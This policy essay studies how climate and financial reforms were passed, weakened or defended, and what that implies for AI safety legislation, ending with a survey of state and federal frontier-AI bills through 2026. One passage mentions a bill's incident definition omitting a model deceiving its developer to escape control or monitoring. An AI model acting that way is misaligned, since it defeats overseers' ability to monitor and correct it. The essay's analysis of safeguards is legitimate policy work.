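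Ohio's legislature passed its renewable energy law almost unanimously in 2008. In 2014, utilities and their allies got the legislature to freeze it for two years. A new law in 2019 cut the renewable target and subsidised nuclear and coal plants. Federal prosecutors later showed that the utility FirstEnergy and its affiliates had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House, whom a jury convicted in 2023. In Arizona, the largest utility secretly spent millions on the 2014 election of its regulators. Kansas made its renewable target voluntary in 2015.

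Stokes chose states that had serious fights, so we can't tell from these cases how often laws weaken. Many other states raised their targets in the same period. Texas's 1999 law helped create a wind industry large enough to defend the law. An AI safety law could create similar defenders if it required outside testing, because the testing firms would lose business if it were repealed. Those firms would also have a reason to support expensive, useless tests, so the law would need some check on the tests' quality.

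In August 2022, Congress finally passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories and mostly avoided limits on emissions. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) credits the quality of many of the law's provisions to organisations that had spent years working out policies and getting to know politicians and their staff. Estimates of the law's cost ranged from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than a trillion.

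Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster, with 50 senators and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. They hoped its energy subsidies would survive because much of the new investment went to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to be careful with the energy credits, but almost all of them later voted for the tax and spending law of July 2025, which repealed or shortened many of the credits. That law also passed the Senate through reconciliation, by the same margin and with the vice president breaking the tie.

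The 2025 law ended the credits for buyers of electric cars that September and those for home solar panels at the end of the year. Wind and solar projects qualify for credits only if they started construction by July 4, 2026 or are running by the end of 2027. Credits for batteries, nuclear power and geothermal energy last into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese suppliers. The law also kept the credit for capturing carbon. Congress postponed the 2022 law's fee on methane leaks, one of its few penalties, until 2034.

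The subsidies therefore gave partial protection. They kept some Republican support for technologies the party already liked, but local investment alone did not outweigh party loyalty and the wish to pay for tax cuts. A simple majority in the Senate can also repeal a tax credit through reconciliation, whereas repealing a regulatory law normally takes 60 votes. An AI safety law would normally need 60 votes to pass as well, so it would be harder both to pass and to repeal than the Inflation Reduction Act.

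### Which climate lessons fit AI

*To Address AI Risks* recommends a long game of building organisations, gathering a wide range of allies and winning small victories before a big opportunity comes. The climate record supports the first part of that advice, since the 2022 law drew on decades of preparation. But the essay assumed that the really serious AI risks were some way off. An article in *Resources*, a magazine about environmental economics, points out that some experts now describe AI catastrophes within several years. The climate campaign, like the one for tobacco control, took decades, so it is a poor model for that timetable.

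*Resources* borrows an argument from the economist Martin Weitzman, who held that a small chance of catastrophic warming justified strong policies even if much milder warming was most likely. People can accept the same argument about AI without agreeing on the probability of a disaster, as long as they agree that it is too high to ignore. Opponents can reply that slowing AI also carries a small chance of a very large loss, such as a medical breakthrough that comes too late, so the argument cannot settle how strict a rule should be.

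*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), by a climate campaigner, warns safety groups against relying on facts and fear. It cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64% of people chose job loss as a concern and 27% chose AI escaping human control. A campaign that included jobs and children's safety could reach more people, as Skocpol recommends, but it might also lead to a law on those issues that does nothing about the most dangerous models.

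According to the essay, climate campaigners also expected too much from disasters. Floods and heatwaves shocked people, but life then returned to normal because for a long time no movement was strong enough to keep up the pressure. The essay also suggests that campaigners were wrong to write off China, which refused binding targets for years and now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. But China expanded its solar industry partly for profit, and restraint in AI development offers no comparable export market, so this example is only weak evidence that China would accept limits.

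Cheap clean technology brought about many of the emissions cuts that climate laws failed to achieve. According to *To Address AI Risks*, solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, and companies now buy them to save money. The essay argues that safe AI is unlikely ever to be more profitable than unsafe AI. If that is right, AI safety depends more on binding rules than climate protection does. Evidence of AI risk is also harder to present than evidence of warming, because researchers disagree about how to measure a model's danger, whereas anyone can measure the temperature.

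Other differences favour AI safety advocates. Cutting emissions means replacing power stations, vehicles and heating systems at a cost of trillions of dollars, and voters notice the price of petrol. Testing and reporting rules would cost far less and would fall on a handful of companies, some of which already say that their products could be dangerous. AI safety also still has supporters in both parties, as climate policy did when McCain was sponsoring bills. Insider bargaining therefore has a better chance than it had in 2010. But USCAP's leaders kept counting on McCain after his votes had changed. Safety groups can avoid that mistake by checking their Republican allies' recent votes, and not just their speeches, before building a bill around them.

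## Financial regulation after the 2008 crash

In July 2010, the same month Senate leaders gave up on the climate bill, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest overhaul of American financial regulation since the 1930s. Banks had lobbied hard against much of it. But the investment bank Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt in September 2008, credit markets had frozen, and unemployment had risen from 4.5% in April 2007 to 10.1% in October 2009. Even then, the act passed the Senate with exactly the 60 votes it needed.

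### A coalition with $1.5 million

Consumer groups and trade unions launched Americans for Financial Reform (AFR) in the spring of 2009. It grew to more than 250 organisations, including civil rights, small business and older people's groups. Woolley and Ziegler's *The Two-Tiered Politics of Financial Reform in the United States* (2011) puts AFR's annual budget at about $1.5 million and describes the coalition as the first cohesive voice from outside the industry in American financial politics.

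Finance, insurance and property companies reported spending more than $450 million on federal lobbying in 2010, about 300 times the budget of Americans for Financial Reform (AFR). The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the companies also lobbied on taxes and many other issues, and AFR's members had their own staff and budgets.

### An agency designed before the crash

In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, published an article called *Unsafe at Any Rate*. She pointed out that Americans couldn't buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning their house down, but could get a mortgage that carried the same chance of losing the house. She proposed a commission to regulate loans and credit cards as another agency regulated toasters.

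After the crash, Congress created a panel to oversee the bank bailout, and the Senate majority leader appointed Warren to it in November 2008. This gave her an official platform, and she became the panel's chair and appeared often on television. The panel recommended a consumer regulator in January 2009, and supporters in Congress introduced a bill in March. The Treasury was still undecided in late May, but in June the Obama administration included the agency in the plan that became the starting point for Dodd-Frank.

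Consumer groups also had allies inside the Treasury. Kastner reports in *Forging Legitimizing Coalitions* that Treasury official Michael Barr and his team consulted the groups several times before publishing the plan, and that one of Barr's senior staff came from a consumer organisation. A bank lobbyist told Kastner that the industry felt "cut out of the process".

Woolley and Ziegler treat the agency as a classic case of Kingdon's policy window. As with the drug law of 1962, the remedy only loosely matched the crisis: few observers thought ordinary consumer lending was the main cause of the crash, though it contributed. To repeat Warren's success, an AI safety group would need more than a published proposal. It would help to have people in official posts, such as on advisory panels and committee staffs, before an accident happens.

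### What the industry won back

Early in 2009, financial companies doubted that anyone would seriously consider a consumer agency. Once the agency appeared in the administration's plan, a lobbyist for the Financial Services Roundtable, a trade group, told a newspaper that "our goal is to kill it". The companies failed to kill it, but they got several of the changes they wanted.

| What the industry wanted | Result in the 2010 law |
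|---|---|
| No separate consumer agency | Lost. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau inside the Federal Reserve, the central bank |
| Federal rules that override stronger state laws | Lost. Stronger state laws stay in force |
| No duty to offer simple, standard loans | Won |
| Existing regulators keep enforcing the rules at smaller banks | Won, for banks with up to $10 billion in assets |
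| Other regulators can check the bureau | Partly won. A council of regulators can block a rule by a two-thirds vote if it endangers the banking system |
| No authority over car dealers | Won |

Car dealers had done little to cause the crash, and every member of Congress had some in their district. Consumer, military and civil rights groups opposed exempting dealers from oversight by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Consumer Federation of America (2010) warned that existing regulators lacked the resources to oversee a market with 50 to 60 million transactions a year. But in the Senate, the exemption became linked to a stricter limit on banks' trading, which gave reformers who wanted the limit a reason to tolerate the exemption. The bureau could still supervise the lenders that financed the dealers' loans.

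Start-ups and universities could have the same role in a fight over AI regulation that car dealers had in the fight over financial regulation. Exempting them would add little risk if the danger came only from the largest models, which few of them can afford to train. The risk would be greater if a small company could make a dangerous system by modifying a model that someone else had released.

### Why advocates did less well on derivatives and bank size

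A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Before the crash, banks arranged many of these contracts privately, so nobody knew who would lose money if a large bank failed. AFR wanted all derivatives traded on public exchanges. The law moved most standard contracts to clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both, but it left exemptions for companies outside finance.

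Kastner argues that the consumer groups succeeded because public anger made politicians want allies with moral authority. That anger pushed finance out of the quiet politics that Culpepper describes. A lobbyist said of trying to help the biggest banks, "There was not a lot I could do." But Kastner relies largely on interviews with people who had an interest in the story, and advocates may exaggerate their influence while lobbyists may play theirs down. Public anger also can't explain why the results differed on derivatives, where it was just as strong.

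Pagliari and Young (2014), in *Leveraged Interests*, coded more than 20,000 responses to official consultations in several countries between 1996 and 2012 to see who got involved besides the targeted firms. In finance, 52% of business responses came from the kind of firm that the rule targeted, compared with 84% in farming and telecoms. The rest came from elsewhere in finance (25%) and from other industries (24%). Almost every company needs credit, so banks can find allies who will warn that a rule would hurt the wider economy. These allies have contacts that banks lack, and politicians find it easier to be seen helping them than helping banks.

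Caterpillar, IBM and Boeing objected to the new rules on derivatives before congressional committees had taken them up. In August 2009, companies that used derivatives to protect themselves against changes in prices or exchange rates formed a coalition, and business-friendly Democrats won them an exemption in the House's draft. Gary Gensler, the chairman of the agency that would regulate most derivatives, warned that banks could use the exemption to keep much of their own trading outside the rules. Other derivatives users, including truckers, farmers, heating oil dealers and some airlines, blamed speculators for distorting prices and sided with the reformers against broad exemptions.

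AI developers have similar potential allies, because hospitals, banks and software firms increasingly depend on their models. A developer facing a licensing bill could ask these customers to complain about higher prices. Advocates could reduce this risk by drafting the bill so that its duties fall only on developers, and by showing large customers the draft early. They would also need to check, as Gensler did, whether a developer could use an exemption meant for its customers.

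White House support probably mattered too, as it did in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample. The Obama administration backed the consumer agency from June 2009 but wanted to keep most existing banks and regulators in place. The Senate voted 61 to 33 against an amendment to cap the size of the largest banks. Advocates of the amendment also had public anger on their side, but they lacked the president's support.

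One strict derivatives rule did pass, partly because of an election. Unions angry with Senator Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas backed a more liberal rival in her May 2010 primary. Lincoln then proposed that banks move their derivatives trading into separately funded companies, and much of the proposal became law. Congress repealed most of it in December 2014, before the largest banks had to comply, through a clause in a spending bill that kept the government open. The New York Times had reported in 2013 that Citigroup lobbyists drafted most of an earlier House bill with the same aim.

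### The Volcker rule after the law passed

Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted to stop banks with government-insured deposits from trading for their own profit. He proposed this in January 2009, but it made no progress for a year. In January 2010, with the public furious about bankers' bonuses, President Obama endorsed it as the Volcker rule. In April, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, charged Goldman Sachs with fraud, and senators pushed for a stricter version. To win the vote of Scott Brown, the new Republican senator from Massachusetts, negotiators then let banks put up to 3% of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds.

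Five agencies still had to write the detailed rule, and they received roughly 8,000 public letters before they began. *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) reports that about 91% were copies, sometimes with a sentence or two added, of a form letter that AFR and two other groups had given their members. Private citizens wrote another 515 letters themselves, averaging 86 words each. The writers called bankers "hogs" and "criminals" but offered almost no advice on how to write the rule. The longest submission, from the securities industry's trade association, was 19,500 words long.

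Krawiec also used the agencies' meeting logs to count contacts about the rule between July 2010, when the law passed, and October 2011, when the agencies published a draft.

| Who met the regulators | Contacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Financial institutions | 351 | 78% |
| Law firms representing the industry | 35 | 8% |
| Financial trade associations and their lobbyists | 32 | 7% |
| Public interest, labour and research groups | 19 | 4% |
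| Volcker, the rule's two Senate sponsors and their staffs | 12 | 3% |

JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 contacts, almost as many as the 31 in the last two rows combined. There were fewer separate meetings than contacts, because 27 institutions attending one meeting count as 27 contacts. But most of the advocates' contacts were also group meetings. Goldman Sachs's chief executive, by contrast, met the head of the SEC and two of her senior staff with no other company present.

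Nobody kept similar logs while Congress was writing the law, so Krawiec's figures can't show exactly how much the balance shifted. Woolley and Ziegler provide a partial comparison. In June 2010, congressional leaders began limiting meetings with the industry, and bank lobbyists complained about losing face-to-face access. Within months, the lobbyists had regular access to the regulators.

Krawiec had expected some financial firms to support a strict rule. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks, for example, and large investors might have wanted protection from banks that traded against their own clients. But hedge funds worried about losing the banks' investments, and large investors hardly took part. Safety advocates who expect AI companies to police one another should check whether those companies take part when an agency writes the detailed rules.

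The fight continued after the draft appeared. Roll Call's *Rules of the Game* (2011) described the financial industry's record spending on lobbying. Banks also asked their clients to write to regulators, and some recommended consultants and law firms to help, according to Demos' *Wall Street's Backlash Against Reform*. On the other side, The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule* describes a group of protesters, including lawyers and former finance professionals, who submitted a comment of about 325 pages identifying specific loopholes. A handful of former AI company employees could do the same for an AI rule, and regulators would probably learn more from their comment than from another 7,000 form letters.

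The agencies finished the rule in December 2013. By then JPMorgan had lost more than $6 billion on trades it had described as protection against other risks, and the final text limited banks' ability to justify trades that way. The loss was a second focusing event, and it came while officials were still deciding the details. Ziegler and Woolley (2016), in *After Dodd-Frank*, conclude that small advocacy groups did significantly better against the industry in these years than existing theories predict, partly by keeping attention on reform, so we can't determine who won by counting meetings.

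Delay was a partial victory for the industry. Nearly three years after the law passed, agencies had written only 38% of the 398 rules it required, according to a Common Dreams opinion article (2013).

### Specialist watchdogs

Better Markets, which the hedge fund manager Michael Masters helped to found in 2010, focuses on how laws are implemented after they pass. Its lawyers write detailed comments to agencies and file briefs when companies challenge rules in court. Such challenges can succeed. In 2011, a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' rights after finding that the agency had assessed the rule's costs badly. Because Better Markets depends on a rich founder, it can face the same questions about its funding as AI safety groups, particularly since some financial firms gain from rules on others.

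European legislators went further and created their own opposition to the bank lobby. Kastner (2017), in *From Outsiders to Insiders*, describes how 22 members of the European Parliament started the effort that led to Finance Watch, a non-profit group, in 2011. The European Commission helped fund it, and parliaments regularly invited its experts to testify. The Commission also set up an advisory group on financial services that excluded industry representatives. Kastner drew on more than 70 interviews in Brussels and found that companies failed to stop new consumer protections.

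Public money could similarly give AI safety groups a source of income besides a few donors. It would also let a hostile government cut their budgets, and a group that depends on the Commission may hesitate to criticise it.

### What the rules cost

The industry's best argument against the Volcker rule concerned market making. A bank that buys bonds from a client and holds them until another buyer appears provides a service, but its position looks much like a bet on the price. *The Volcker Rule* (Krawiec and Liu, 2015) found that much of the lobbying was about how broadly to exempt market making. If the exemption is too narrow, banks hold fewer bonds, and investors may struggle to sell in a panic.

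A 2016 working paper by Federal Reserve staff and an outside economist found some evidence of this. Downgraded corporate bonds became harder to trade after the rule took effect, because the banks it covered did less market making and other dealers did not make up the difference. Americans for Financial Reform replied that the paper was not an official Federal Reserve report and did not show that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits. That is correct, but the group could not show that the benefits exceeded the costs either, because the value of preventing a bailout is hard to measure.

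Other parts of Dodd-Frank also had drawbacks. The law capped the fees that large banks charge shops for debit card payments, and Federal Reserve economists later found that those banks offered fewer free accounts. Volcker disliked the 298-page draft of his rule and said he would have preferred a four-page law, though the draft was long partly because banks had asked for exceptions. Regulators simplified the rule in 2019.

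### How much of Dodd-Frank has lasted

Dodd-Frank placed every bank with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. Barney Frank, one of the law's two namesakes, came to think this threshold was too low and later joined the board of a bank that stood to benefit from a higher one. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and exempted most small banks from the Volcker rule. Seventeen senators in the Democratic caucus voted for the change, many of them on behalf of local banks.

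Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023. A Federal Reserve review attributed the failure mainly to the bank's managers, but also to weaker rules and less forceful supervision after 2018. Michael Barr, who led the review, had helped design Dodd-Frank and was hardly neutral. Defenders of the 2018 law replied that supervisors had seen the bank's problems and failed to act.

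The consumer bureau has faced a more serious threat. Its designers gave it a director whom the president could not easily dismiss and funded it through the Federal Reserve, so that Congress would not vote on its budget each year. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could fire the director at will, though it upheld the funding in 2024. President Trump fired the director in February 2025, and a new acting director told staff to stop work. That July, Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, a reduction that Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, puts at roughly half. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) opposed the bureau's proposal to supervise fewer large debt collectors, credit reporting companies and car finance companies.

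Late in 2025 the administration tried to cut off the bureau's remaining money, arguing that it could come only from the Federal Reserve's profits and that there were none. More than 20 state attorneys general sued. In September 2026, a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the bureau's head could not refuse to replenish its funds, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*. The administration had already suspended the policy. Two other judges had reached similar decisions, according to Berry (2026) in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*.

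The bureau's staff are less secure. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an appeals court stopped the administration from dismissing nearly two-thirds of them. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes a narrower decision, in which the court refused to approve the layoffs immediately and sent the plan to a lower court for review.

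Downs was right that an agency can outlive the anger that created it, but the bureau's survival has depended on judges. An AI safety agency could face a similar attack from a president who opposed its work. Dodd-Frank partly guarded against this by keeping stronger state laws in force and letting state attorneys general enforce many of the federal consumer protections, so states could still bring cases when the bureau would not.

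## What happened to AI safety bills from 2024 to 2026

Dodd-Frank set federal minimums and let states go further, but on AI the states acted first. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress had passed no comparable law by December 4, 2026. The table compares the best-known state bills.

| Bill | Strictest version | What the sponsors gave up | Result |
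|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | safety plans, yearly outside audits, the ability to shut a model down, lawsuits over catastrophic harm | a new state agency, perjury charges, most lawsuits before harm occurs | governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, outside audits from 2030 | the audits | governor signed it, September 2025 |
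| RAISE Act, New York | safety plans, incident reports, no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | the limit on releases, about nine-tenths of the maximum fines | governor signed it, December 2025 |

### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

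OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Other critics feared that companies would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, because a developer can't shut down copies it no longer controls. Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk.

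Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, largely in response to Anthropic, which then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The other large opponents still opposed it. The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, when a small model used in a risky setting could be just as dangerous.

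Newsom asked three experts to lead a report on what California should do instead. They included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, outside checks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener then rewrote SB 53, originally a modest whistleblower bill, to follow much of the report. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar turn from liability to transparency in New York and Michigan, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

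Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of setting its own requirements. Trade associations still opposed the bill. Under SB 1047, a developer whose violation caused serious harm could have been fined up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so each fine would be less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue.

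SB 53 also regulates models by size, so Newsom's stated reason for vetoing the first bill does not explain why he signed this one. He more likely signed it because its duties are lighter. The expert report that made the case for SB 53 may also have helped, since one of its co-authors had opposed the first bill. But Newsom chose the experts himself, and if he already wanted to sign a moderate bill, he could have commissioned the report to justify that.

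### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, while the legislature was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, a small advocacy group that had co-sponsored the bill. By Calvin's account, OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

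OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from restructuring. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, so OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was working with him. Kwon called the subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Encode denied taking money from Musk, and Calvin saw the demand as an attempt to intimidate critics.

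OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, because he had donated years earlier to one of the recipients, the Future of Life Institute. It is less clear why a dispute about OpenAI's corporate structure required messages about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the company's conduct did not look good.

The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, but they burdened groups with only a handful of staff, who had to find lawyers and search their records. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog, said insurers refused to cover his organisation afterwards. Safety groups that criticise a company involved in a major lawsuit should therefore set aside money for legal help.

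### How New York's bill changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, whose campaign for Congress later drew heavy spending from the AI industry. The sponsors had already dropped a requirement for outside audits, but the bill still barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

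Technology trade groups and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to reject the bill or weaken it. New York governors can sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, called chapter amendments. Hochul proposed replacing most of the bill's text with California's. The final agreement removed the limit on releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and applied the main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The legislature passed the amendments in 2026.

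The sponsors kept some provisions stronger than California's. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will oversee them. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favourably of the law but also asked for a national one.

In both states, large majorities of legislators passed stricter bills than the governor would accept. Safety groups and companies then still had to persuade one person, the governor. An outspent group should therefore save some effort for the weeks after the final vote.

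### The 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Because the Senate was using budget reconciliation, each part of the bill needed a real effect on the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to meet this condition by requiring states to accept the moratorium if they wanted federal broadband money.

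The moratorium threatened many laws besides those on AI safety. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and fake sexual images. Musicians wanted to protect a Tennessee law against copying their voices. Conservatives such as Steve Bannon objected to doing large technology companies a favour. The companies were divided too, since Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium.

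Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, tried to split this coalition. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws protecting children and artists, provided those laws did not place an undue burden on AI. Child-safety groups and others said the exemption was too weak, and Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

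That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz voted to remove the clause once he had clearly lost. The coalition fits Junk's finding that alliances of different interests do better on issues that attract many lobbyists. AI safety groups were only one part of it, and most of the other members were defending laws unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Supporters of preemption have since tried to give those members less reason to oppose it. The December 2025 executive order directed officials drafting a preemption bill to exempt state child-safety laws, and a federal bill introduced in July 2026 also protected them. A narrower bill that cancelled only the state laws on developers' safety plans would leave AI safety groups with fewer allies. AI safety groups could prepare by asking unions, child-safety groups and state officials now whether they would oppose such a bill.

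### Where preemption stands now

| Date | Attempt | Result by December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | ten-year moratorium in the tax and spending bill | the Senate removed it |
| November–December 2025 | clause for the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | executive order against state AI laws | in effect, but cannot cancel a state law by itself |
| March 2026 | White House proposal for a national standard | Congress has not enacted it |
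| June 2026 | draft Great American AI Act, with three years of preemption | sponsors replaced it with a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws | still a proposal in late November |
| July 2026 | original FRONTIER Act, which would preempt some new state duties on developers | its Democratic co-lead revised it in November |
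| September 2026 | Senate draft combining federal safety duties with preemption | Congress has not passed it |

After the Senate defeated the moratorium, Republican lawmakers tried again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). That attempt also failed, and on December 11 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws also became ineligible for some broadband funds.

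Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers this dispute, including the later attempts to override state laws. An executive order is not a statute, so the administration needs either an act of Congress or a court ruling that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

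A state may weaken a law before a court rules on it, as Colorado did. Its 2024 AI law dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced the law in May 2026 with one based on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the change removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law and the legislature had already postponed it.

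The June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put safety advocates in a harder position because it combined preemption of state laws with real federal duties, such as requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a reportable incident was broader than the state laws' in one respect, because it did not require actual harm. But the definition left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

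Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption of state laws, according to a news report on ArcaMax. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but judged that preemption would make it do more harm than good. Henry Wallace took a similar position on the 1938 drug bill, when he preferred the old law to a new one with a damaging clause.

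The criticism had some effect. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they limited preemption to new state duties on developers involving risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, pointed out that it left states free to regulate how people use AI. But transparency and incident reporting are the core of the laws California and New York had passed.

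In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states strengthen federal requirements but not weaken them. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could require a report within 24 hours but could not give them a week. Somebody would have to decide harder cases, such as whether a state law that requires faster reports from fewer companies is more protective.

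Opponents can fairly object that a federal law that sets only minimum standards leaves companies with different rules in different states. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI law can help consumers and industry only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws. Current state laws on frontier models are similar enough that complying with all of them should not be very expensive for a large developer. That could change if California adopts much stricter rules.

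### The federal bills of late 2026

House committees passed 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). President Trump remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

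The proposals nevertheless became stricter after a run of AI incidents, resignations from AI companies and the November elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main ones on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

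| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks the models | independent organisations | independent organisations | government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules before release | no binding federal safety standards | developer needs government approval | model must meet government safety standards |
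| Unusual feature | treats AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk | full licensing system | limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Its regulator could require a company to keep a specified level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy stressed that Utah and other states could still set their own safeguards. A Republican who values states' rights can therefore support a strict federal law if it leaves room for stricter state laws.

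The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Some advocates fear that AI will have become much more dangerous by then. But a shorter delay would give the regulator less time to hire people who can test the models.

Strengthening the bills may have reduced Republican support. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In December, Obernolte was still talking to Trahan about the revised version but had not formally signed on. The MONITOR Act had no Republican sponsor.

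The companies' support also has limits. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023 (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*), but opposed much lighter duties in California a year later. In October 2026, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than under current law. Anthropic's support for state bills did not guarantee that it would support the strictest federal bill available.

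Bills that have not passed expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

California may act sooner. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report Newsom commissioned that recommends that the state be able to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised that, starting in January, he would work with the legislature on the report's recommendations.

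### How AI became a partisan issue

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied state politics in the years when AI was not clearly associated with either party in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. About 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Almost half would support a law requiring risk assessments for certain AI products.

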